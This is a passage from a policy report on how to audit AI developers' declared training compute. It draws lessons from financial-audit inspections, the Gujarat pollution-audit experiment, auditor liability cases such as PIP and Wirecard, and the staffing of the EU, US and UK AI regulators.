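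The board's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. Across all firms, that share was 39% in 2024 and nearly half in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The Big Four's combined rate was lower, at 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms.

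These rates don't show how many audits are deficient overall, because the board picks most of the audits it inspects based on risk. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 by risk, 12 at random and four to examine particular topics. They found three deficient audits, all among the 48 chosen by risk. Finding none among the 12 random audits is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

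A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. In one of the three Deloitte cases, the auditor had tested too small a sample of a client's revenue. Inspectors read parts of the auditor's file and the client's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the client's books. Inspecting compute audits this way would check less than back-checks would. An inspector could confirm that an auditor had examined enough logs, but could not tell whether the developer had falsified them.

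### The Oversight Board after 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the Big Four's very good inspection results reflect better audits or a weaker inspector.

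At the earlier pace of improvement, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. According to the article, the probability that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% is one in 14,000. That rules out bad luck in 2024 and good luck in 2025, but not a change in how inspectors chose or judged their cases. A year earlier, the board published a study explaining the improvement, but this time it offered no explanation.

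The article also cites the dates on the reports. The four reports for 2024 all carried the same date, while those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks. An audit firm has 30 days to challenge a draft, and the board may remove findings in response. The process is confidential, so the article's suggestion that this happened is speculation. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are evidence against general leniency, but they are consistent with the article's narrower suspicion that the board favoured the largest and most influential firms.

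The board is still active. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the board's staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they had inspected for 2025, and that its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027. By law, the board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. It released more such criticisms on 1 September. PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) proposes amending the board's standard on those controls.

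Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit with government-approved standards. It would not depend on developers or auditors for income, but the events of 2025 show how quickly a hostile administration could replace its leaders. That would be harder if the leaders had fixed terms, the body's budget were set by statute, and it had to publish how many draft findings it dropped after a firm objected.

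### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on auditors' incentives, whereas most studies of the subject compare firms or countries that differ in many ways. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had since 1996 hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions in three visits a year.

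The old system had several of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could remove a dishonest auditor. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently skipping measurements.

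The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. These colleges didn't compete for the same audits.
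- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were, so the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. They had evidently been writing down figures just low enough to pass, since 73% of their readings for soot and other particles from boilers were between 75% and 100% of the limit, against 19% of the colleges' readings.

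The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. This is good evidence that these firms reported more honestly because the new rules rewarded honesty.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed audit system than at plants in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings,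 the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Every reformed plant got random assignment, the central fund and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-measured the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor might skip measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost.

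The study provides some weak evidence about the separate effects. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at plants in the reformed system but not at the others. But the researchers didn't randomise when that pay began, so something else may have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system reported more accurately when a college had recently checked their work elsewhere.

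The experiment shows that rotation and the threat of removal weren't enough in the old system, where plants chose the auditors and few people checked the readings. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in the assignments. Plants pay a fixed fee, and experts recheck the auditors' work, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*. Duflo and her colleagues warn that results could weaken over time, for example if the people rechecking the auditors' work began to collude with them.

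### The rules rewritten for compute auditors

| Rule | Version for compute | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Independent directors choose the auditor | They too may want a low figure |
| Limits on other services | The auditor sells the developer no advice on training, chips or counting compute | Few firms could live on compute audits alone |
| Partner rotation | A new lead auditor after five years | A small firm may have only one qualified person |
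| Firm rotation | A new firm after a fixed term | There may be no other eligible firm |
| Cooling-off | A year's wait for staff moving in either direction | Most people with the skills work for developers |
| Fee dependence | No developer supplies more than 15% of the firm's income | A specialist firm would need at least seven developers |
| Public inspection | Officials reopen audits and re-measure some totals | Too few audits to give each firm a reliable error rate |
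| Gujarat's package | Random assignment, a central fund, back-checks and accuracy pay | Ranking auditors by quarters makes little sense with five firms |

Independent directors appoint a company's financial auditor because managers' and shareholders' interests can conflict. False accounts can cheat shareholders, so the directors who represent them have a reason to want an honest auditor. But a company that reports compute below a threshold avoids legal duties, and its shareholders may welcome that as much as its managers do. A regulator should therefore assign compute auditors, as California's experts have suggested for safety evaluations.

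The fee limit would favour large accounting and testing companies. If a specialist firm earned equal fees from seven developers, each would supply just over 14% of its income. Ten developers could support only one such firm. A large company has thousands of other clients and could comply easily, but it might have to hire people who can read training logs. A central fund would do more to reduce fee dependence.

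Paying auditors for accuracy is easier to adapt. The regulator could pay each auditor according to how close its figure is to the re-measured total, instead of ranking auditors against one another. Because the Gujarat auditors often reported readings just below the limit, the regulator could also check whether declared totals bunch just below 10^25 FLOP. Bunching would be weaker evidence of fraud for compute than it was in Gujarat, because a developer can plan a training run to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

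### When no auditor is eligible

Audit rules that are each reasonable can together leave nobody to do the audit. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit compute. The first is the developer's current auditor and has reached the end of its term. The second sold the developer advice on training efficiency last year. At the third, the only engineer who can read the logs worked for the developer until eight months ago. The fourth already earns too much of its income from the developer, and the fifth has just lost its accreditation.

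The length of the terms also affects how many firms are needed. If a firm could serve three years and then had to stay away for four, each developer would need at least three eligible firms. With the EU's ten-year limit, two would be enough. But ten years is longer than Anthropic and xAI have existed, so that limit would hardly constrain a compute auditor.

A developer could use the cooling-off rule to get rid of a strict auditor. Under the American rule, a company that hires a member of its audit team as finance chief disqualifies the whole audit firm for a year. If a compute law applied the same rule to the head of a developer's training clusters, the developer could force a change of firm by hiring its most demanding auditor for that job. It would be better to make the auditor wait before taking the job, as the EU does. California's AB 1405 also restricts individuals, by keeping certain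 former employees of the client off the audit team for a year.

Strict rules can shrink the market further. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped serving public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditors that left seemed to do worse work than their replacements, so their exit may have been beneficial. Compute auditing would start with far fewer firms and could not absorb many departures.

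Legislators could handle this shortage in two ways. They could let the regulator waive an independence rule and then re-measure every total the conflicted firm approved. Or they could send the audit to government inspectors or publicly appointed experts whenever no private firm qualifies. In the first years, most audits near a threshold might go to these inspectors or experts. Duflo and her colleagues suggest keeping an assigned auditor for more than a year where learning a client's systems is costly. This would also make better use of a small pool of auditors.

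### Pressure that doesn't come from fees

Independence rules in finance mostly concern money and jobs, but AI evaluators also worry about losing access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, a CalMatters story from October 2026, quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's auditor laws. She said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR described much the same "soft pressure" to state senators that month.

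Both were talking about safety evaluations, where developers can usually decide whom to admit and what to show them. A compute auditor would face the same problem if it needed the developer's permission to read the logs. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. With a pool, a developer couldn't threaten to withhold fees, but it could still punish a critical evaluator by refusing to let it return.

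More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as their own safety staff and leave them full control over what they write. A developer that granted this voluntarily could withdraw it after a bad report. For compute, the law could give whichever auditor the regulator assigns a right to see the chip records, so that the developer could not shut it out. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment is compulsory, which can make it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. This is a serious drawback for safety work but matters less for compute, where the auditor needs only complete records and a correct total.

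## Civil and criminal liability for certifying a false compute report

Liability gives an auditor a reason to refuse to certify a false compute figure, because the auditor may face a lawsuit, fine or prosecution for approving it. It supplements independence rules, which remove some of the auditor's reasons to approve a false figure. No court appears to have ruled on a compute audit, so the evidence on such liability comes from disputes over breast implants, company accounts and ships.

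### Deceived, careless or dishonest

The developer in the earlier example used 30.84 million H100-hours and declared 6.8 million. An auditor that signed a report confirming the lower figure may have been deceived, careless or dishonest. A deceived auditor did all the work that its contract and professional standards required, but forged invoices fooled it. A careless auditor had the genuine invoice in its files and never compared it with the declaration. A dishonest auditor compared them, saw the gap and signed anyway. Courts often treat an auditor that signs without caring whether the figure is true like one that lies.

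| Who acts | Deceived auditor | Careless auditor | Dishonest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client, under its contract | No breach | Can claim its losses | Can claim only if it took no part in the lie |
| Third parties who relied on the report | No claim | A claim only if the auditor owed them a duty | A claim for fraud, open to more people |
| Investors, under US securities law | Usually no claim | A claim mainly over public share offerings | A claim if the lie caused their loss |
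| Prosecutors | No crime | Usually no crime | False statements, fraud or destruction of records |

The audited developer has the simplest claim. If a careless audit led an honest developer to believe that it was below the European threshold, and the European Commission then fined it, the developer could try to recover the fine from the auditor. The auditor would reply that developers are responsible for their own figures, and the audit contract may limit the auditor's liability. A developer whose managers falsified the figure would usually fail, since courts are reluctant to compensate a company for its own fraud.

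Third parties face a harder test. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a balance sheet that the accounting firm had certified for an insolvent rubber importer. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim, because a careless slip could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But it allowed the lender to pursue a fraud claim, and a jury could infer fraud if the accountants did not genuinely believe what they signed. Some American states have since let a limited group of intended readers sue for negligence.

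Britain's highest court reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company and then taken it over, relying on audited accounts that overstated its profits. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a group supervise the managers, not to help investors decide what to buy. Whether an auditor owes someone a duty therefore depends heavily on the report's purpose. The purpose of a compute report is to let a regulator determine whether a law applies, so the auditor would most obviously owe a duty to the regulator.

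Investors can also sue under American securities law, but they must usually prove that the auditor lied or was reckless. In a public share offering, however, an auditor that lets the company include its report in the offering documents can be liable unless it proves it investigated reasonably. A confidential compute report to a regulator would rarely appear in those documents.

### When a false report is a crime

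A person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. Someone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years under a statute passed after the Enron scandal. Neither law is limited to accounting, so they could cover an auditor that lied to the Commerce Department about a FLOP total or deleted its copies of the chip logs. An audit that went only to a California agency would generally fall under state law instead.

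Prosecutors have to prove what the auditor knew, and compute audits leave plenty of room for doubt. If a run comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, an auditor who assumes 30% gets 9 × 10^24, below the European threshold. The auditor can call this a professional judgement. To show it was a lie, prosecutors would probably need an email, a witness or logs that the auditor had read and ignored.

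### Few people could prove a loss

Even if the auditor was plainly at fault, anyone suing still has to show that the false figure caused them a loss. The regulator relied on the report most directly but has lost hardly any money, and the developer has gained by avoiding the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

A competitor that obeyed the law could argue that it lost customers to a rival with lower costs. It would have to separate that effect from differences in price, quality and reputation. A shareholder could point to a fall in the share price when the false compute report was exposed, but might never have seen the report.

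Someone harmed by the model has the most sympathetic claim, but must prove that a correct audit would have put the model above the threshold, that the developer would then have had to test the model and reduce its risks, and that the extra precautions would have prevented this particular harm. The auditor can dispute each point. The false figure also does no harm by itself, since the same model is about as dangerous at 9 × 10^24 FLOP as at 1.1 × 10^25.

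Private lawsuits are therefore a weak way to enforce honest compute figures. Fines that a regulator can impose without proving anyone's loss would suit the problem better. Even in the cases below, which had many more victims with provable losses, the results were uneven.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold almost a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010, many of them filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP had hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland carried out 13 audits between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The implants had been rupturing unusually often, and the French health agency uncovered the fraud in an inspection in March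 2010.

PIP went into liquidation, so the victims sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) summarises the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling that, under EU law, a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when they could claim damages. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

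In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, reopened the matter in 2018. TÜV's side had said that it checked PIP's raw-material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), and those records should have prompted further investigation.

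Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier to fill the implants it made. This comparison, much like the nuclear inspectors' material balance, was the decisive evidence. The judges concluded that properly checking the material accounts would have led to surprise inspections and exposed the fraud. They upheld provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 13,456 women, or about €40 million, and rejected the claims of another 6,205 whose documents didn't prove that they had the certified implants.

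A Paris court held TÜV liable only from September 2006. The Cour de cassation overturned that limit in 2023 because PIP's purchases had been too small before then, with none in 2004. It also found that auditors from TÜV's French subcontractor had played down the faults they noted and grown steadily closer to PIP.

In its defence, TÜV Rheinland points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that French criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and that PIP concealed any sign of the unapproved gel from its auditors. Both sets of judgments can be right, because PIP deceived TÜV, but TÜV could have discovered the fraud if it had followed up on information it already had.

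Compensation has come slowly. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the inspectors uncovered the fraud, the Toulon court set final damages of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, as Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports. The women's lawyer expected further decisions over the next two years. A TÜV manager deciding in 2004 how hard to press PIP could reasonably have expected to change jobs or retire before TÜV had to pay any damages.

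The gel calculation is a warning for compute auditors, because under the reasoning in *Schmitt*, an invoice for far more chip-hours than the developer declared would oblige an auditor to investigate. But the French victims were patients whom EU law was meant to protect, and many had suffered anxiety, surgery or injury. A court would not necessarily extend the same protection to someone whose only loss from a false FLOP count was financial.

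### EY and Wirecard

Investors in the German payments company Wirecard have found it much harder to recover their money. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when it emerged that €1.9 billion was missing from accounts in Asia. EY had approved the company's financial statements for years. Shareholders claimed up to €8.5 billion, according to nachrichten.at's *Wirecard-Aktionäre*, and sued EY partly because Wirecard's former managers had little money left to pay them.

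Germany's audit regulator found EY grossly negligent in its audits of Wirecard but did not find that it had meant to deceive. Without criminal intent, EY's liability in a civil case would be capped at €4 million, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). That is less than 0.05% of the shareholders' claims. An auditor who knowingly certified false accounts could have gone to prison for up to three years. The Irish Times also reported that the regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years, and that EY dropped its appeal. Germany has since raised the cap for listed companies to €16 million and removed it where the auditor was grossly negligent.

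In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that investors couldn't pursue EY in the test case meant to settle the main questions for everyone. The test procedure covered false information to the capital market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Investors may still bring separate suits. *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), by the investors' lawyers at Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, reports that the judges noted EY would be liable to investors only for deliberate and immoral harm. The lawyers say they can prove such harm and hope to finish the cases in 2027.

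Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who stands in the client's place, has had more success. According to heise's *Wirecard scandal*, the same court ordered EY to open its audit files to him, except those for 2014 and 2015, for which his claim came too late. An administrator would be just as useful if an AI developer collapsed, but most developers that misreport compute won't collapse.

### The FTX auditor's penalty

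Scholl's example of a feeble penalty is the $745,000 that FTX's accountants, Prager Metis, paid in a September 2024 settlement with the SEC. The SEC alleged that Prager had falsely claimed to follow auditing standards in two reports on FTX, and had failed to grasp the risk in FTX's dealings with a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned. The SEC treated this as negligence, and Prager settled without admitting the allegations. Prager paid about $1.2 million more in a separate case over its independence from other clients.

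About $8 billion of customers' money was missing when FTX failed. The penalty was tiny by comparison, but the SEC did not have to show that any customer had read the audit reports or lost money because of them. A compute regulator would need the same rule, along with the power to set larger fines.

### RINA and borrowed immunity

A private auditor that works for a state might claim the state's sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can't normally be sued in another country's courts. RINA, an Italian company that inspects ships, had certified the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* on behalf of Panama, whose flag the ferry flew. The ferry sank in the Red Sea in 2006, and more than 1,000 people died. When relatives and survivors sued RINA in Genoa, it argued that it shared Panama's immunity.

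The EU's Court of Justice ruled in May 2020 that the Italian court could hear the case unless it found that RINA had exercised public powers. It held that checking a ship against fixed rules, for a fee and under a commercial contract, was not in itself an exercise of such powers. The ruling decided only where the families could sue, not whether RINA had been careless.

An auditor that measures chip-hours and reports the total would look much like RINA. The auditor's claim to immunity would be stronger if the law let it impose penalties or decide for itself whether a developer had to comply. American courts have been more generous to stock exchanges, giving them immunity from private damages suits when they regulate their members under federal law, and a federally licensed IVO might ask for the same. Legislators can avoid the argument by stating in the law whether a licensed auditor is immune.

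### Suing the government instead

Someone harmed by a government inspector's mistake usually has less chance of compensation than TÜV's victims had. Several Wirecard investors sued BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, for failing to stop the fraud. A Frankfurt court dismissed four of these suits in January 2022, ruling that BaFin wasn't liable to individual investors even if it had made mistakes, according to Insurance Journal's *Investors Cannot Sue German Regulator for Wirecard Collapse, Court Rules* (2022). Under German law, claimants must show that officials broke a duty owed to them, as Baker McKenzie's *Wirecard litigation update* (2023) explains. Supervising a market for the public's benefit doesn't normally create a duty to individual investors.

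The US government can be sued for negligence only where Congress has allowed it, mainly in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act's discretionary-function exception bars claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the families of passengers who died in an aircraft fire argued that federal inspectors should never have certified the plane. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the aviation agency had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of examining everything, and courts could not second-guess how it used its limited staff. A compute agency that rechecked four audits out of 40 would have the same defence.

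The exception doesn't protect an official who disobeys a specific order. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without the required test data. A legislature could therefore make compute inspectors easier to sue by giving them specific orders, such as to re-measure every claim within 10% of a threshold. But the 1946 Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation, and that exclusion may well cover an official certificate with the wrong FLOP total.

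Public inspectors answer to courts and legislators instead of private plaintiffs. In the United States, inspectors general, who oversee federal agencies from within, can also read internal files that outsiders never see.

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud shows that these checks can expose inspectors' failures but may come late. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff before he confessed in 2008. Its inspector general published a long and damning account of the missed chances in 2009. Investors who sued the SEC lost because of the discretionary-function exception, so the government paid them nothing for the SEC's failures.

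These checks also depend on politics. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A developer will appeal an inspector's fine in court, but nobody appeals when an inspector wrongly clears a developer. If a friendly official accepts a false figure, it may come to light only if a whistleblower reports it or an inspector general investigates.

### When leniency pays

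A firm that cares only about money will refuse to approve a false figure if:

gain from leniency < chance of detection × (penalty + lost future business)

In an invented example, an auditing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer. If it approves one false compute total, it keeps the client for five more years and gains $5 million. If officials catch the firm, it pays a $10 million penalty and loses $10 million of profit from other clients. These losses would deter the firm only if the chance of detection were above 25%.

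| Situation | Chance of detection | Penalty the firm bears | Lost future business | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials back-check four of 40 audits | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Officials back-check 12 of 40 | 30% | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 12 back-checks, but the firm has only $3 million to pay with | 30% | $3 million | $10 million | $3.9 million |
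| 12 back-checks, but an insurer pays $8 million | 30% | $2 million | $10 million | $3.6 million |
| 12 back-checks, but the law caps the penalty at $4 million | 30% | $4 million | $10 million | $4.2 million |

The expected cost exceeds the $5 million gain only in the second row. Insolvency, insurance or a cap would each make leniency profitable again. The table also assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report and that a penalty always follows. If officials could prove the firm's fault in only half the cases, the expected cost in the second row would drop to $3 million.

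Lost business may be smaller than the table suggests. With only five qualified firms in the market, developers couldn't easily drop one, and some might prefer a firm known for leniency. A small firm's owners could also close it and start another.

Insurance is less of a problem when the auditor plainly lied, because insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud. It is more of a problem when an auditor's leniency looks like carelessness. Insurers can even help by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them, if they can tell which firms are careless. The regulator could help insurers identify these firms by sharing its back-check results.

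Bigger penalties would also fall on honest firms that make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest firm has a 2% chance of making a careless mistake in any audit and that each mistake would cost it $100 million in damages. Its expected liability is $2 million per audit. If it charges $1 million, it will raise its price or leave the market. Lawsuits drove Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, to file for bankruptcy in 1990. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' civil liability, partly because so few firms could audit large companies.

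A compute law could cap damages for ordinary carelessness while leaving liability unlimited for lies, much as Germany now does for auditors of listed companies. It could also hold individual engineers accountable for the reports they sign, through prison sentences or lifetime bans on auditing that neither bankruptcy nor insurance would spare them. Rechecking more certified reports is probably the better place to start, because it would deter leniency without threatening honest firms with ruin.

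### What the AI audit laws provide

The new AI audit laws concern safety practices much more than compute, and they contain little about auditors who make mistakes. California's SB 813 mainly covers how the state designates and supervises IVOs, but one provision affects the developer's position in court. State senator Jerry McNerney first proposed far more protection for developers. His March 2025 bill gave them civil immunity for harm from an AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

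Legislators removed both. The final text, as quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A jury can hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but expects courts to treat an audit as a possible mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt a developer who ignored the auditor's warning about a weakness, because the injured person would want the jury to read the report.

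An honest compute audit would seldom help a developer much in such a case, because a correct FLOP total is no evidence that the developer trained or tested the model carefully. A false audit could do more damage, because if the true total was above California's threshold, the injured person could argue that the developer had escaped its legal duties by misreporting, and ask what else it had got wrong.

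SB 813 doesn't settle whether the injured person could sue the auditor as well, so California's ordinary law would apply. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that, for the most part, only the client can sue over a careless audit. It made an exception for people the auditor meant to influence with its report, but the victim of an AI accident would rarely be one of them.

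The auditor's main risk under the new laws is losing its status. SB 813 requires the state to consider material misrepresentations in audit reports when it writes the procedures for suspending an IVO. Under AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. For compute audits, this rule would preserve evidence long after a developer had replaced its chips, if the auditor had copied the relevant logs or invoices.

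## Where the technical expertise is

A regulator can license compute auditors and fine them for false reports, but it still needs people who can tell whether a training log is genuine and complete. Few people can, and most of them work for the companies that auditors would check.

### What a compute check requires

A full check of a compute claim draws on five skills:

| Skill | Question it answers | Who has it now |
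|---|---|---|
| Reading scheduler and cluster logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long? | Engineers who run clusters for developers, cloud companies and research centres |
| Estimating utilisation | How much work did the chips do in that time? | Performance engineers at developers and chip makers |
| Understanding training methods | Did the developer leave out a stage, such as making synthetic data? | Researchers who have trained large models |
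| Inspecting hardware | Do the chips and meters match the declaration? | Data-centre technicians and hardware security specialists |
| Forensic accounting | Do invoices, power bills and chip purchases agree with the logs? | Accounting firms, tax authorities and fraud investigators |

Forensic accountants are easy to find, and people who can read cluster logs are more common than they may seem. Many public supercomputers and some AI developers use Slurm, open-source software that shares a cluster among jobs, so a government could borrow staff from its own laboratories to read the logs. The hardest people to find are those who can judge whether 30% utilisation is plausible for a particular model on a new chip, or notice that a training history skips a stage. They mostly learn this by training large models, which few organisations can afford.

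A compute auditor doesn't need the knowledge of biology or mental health that evaluating AI models can require. Debates about AI auditors often confuse the skills for checking compute with those for testing dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that evaluating models takes experts in fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

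The two jobs also need different numbers of staff. A longer version of Stein and colleagues' paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), reports a survey of 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits on how to staff each kind of audit. Having experts probe one high-risk model for dangerous abilities might take 10 to 100 people for a month, whereas documenting how a developer designed and trained it would take one or two. The survey didn't cover compute audits, but reviewing the documents behind a compute claim is much closer to the second task.

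### Staff, budgets and pay

The EU's AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute employ many of the officials who work on advanced AI. The UK institute tests models but has no regulatory powers. The European staff figures come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which reports a Commission answer to a member of the European Parliament. The American budget figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and the other figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025). A dash means no current figure appears to be public.

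| | EU AI Office | US CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140 | – | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or more in its safety unit | – | About 90 |
| Budget | €46.5 million | $15 million | £100 million at its launch |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job adverts | Federal pay scales | Above typical civil-service pay |

The two AI Office units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people in total in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in auditing and experts in chips and training infrastructure, but doesn't give the number of posts for each.

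Those contracts run for one year at first and six at most. The Commission can take up to ten years to impose a fine, so an engineer who found a false figure might leave before the case ended. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of interface, a think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

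Hiring for senior posts has also been slow. The AI Office's safety unit had no head until December 2025, as Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, until the summer of 2026.

Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, at least eight times the highest salary in the AI Office's job adverts, though EU staff pay little tax. The gap may be smaller for compute auditors, who don't need to be star researchers. In 2024, Stein and colleagues put typical American pay at $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep-learning engineer and $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant.

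CAISI has the smallest known budget of the three. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing power. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In July he offered an amendment to provide that sum, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. CAISI can bring in outside experts as guest researchers.

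Private organisations publish even less about their relevant skills. The Big Four accounting firms employ roughly 1.5 million people worldwide, and METR is a much smaller non-profit that relies largely on donations. None of them appears to publish how many of its staff could audit a training run, or what it would pay them. Any that hired engineers for compute audits would compete with AI developers for the same people.

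### The EU's scientific panel

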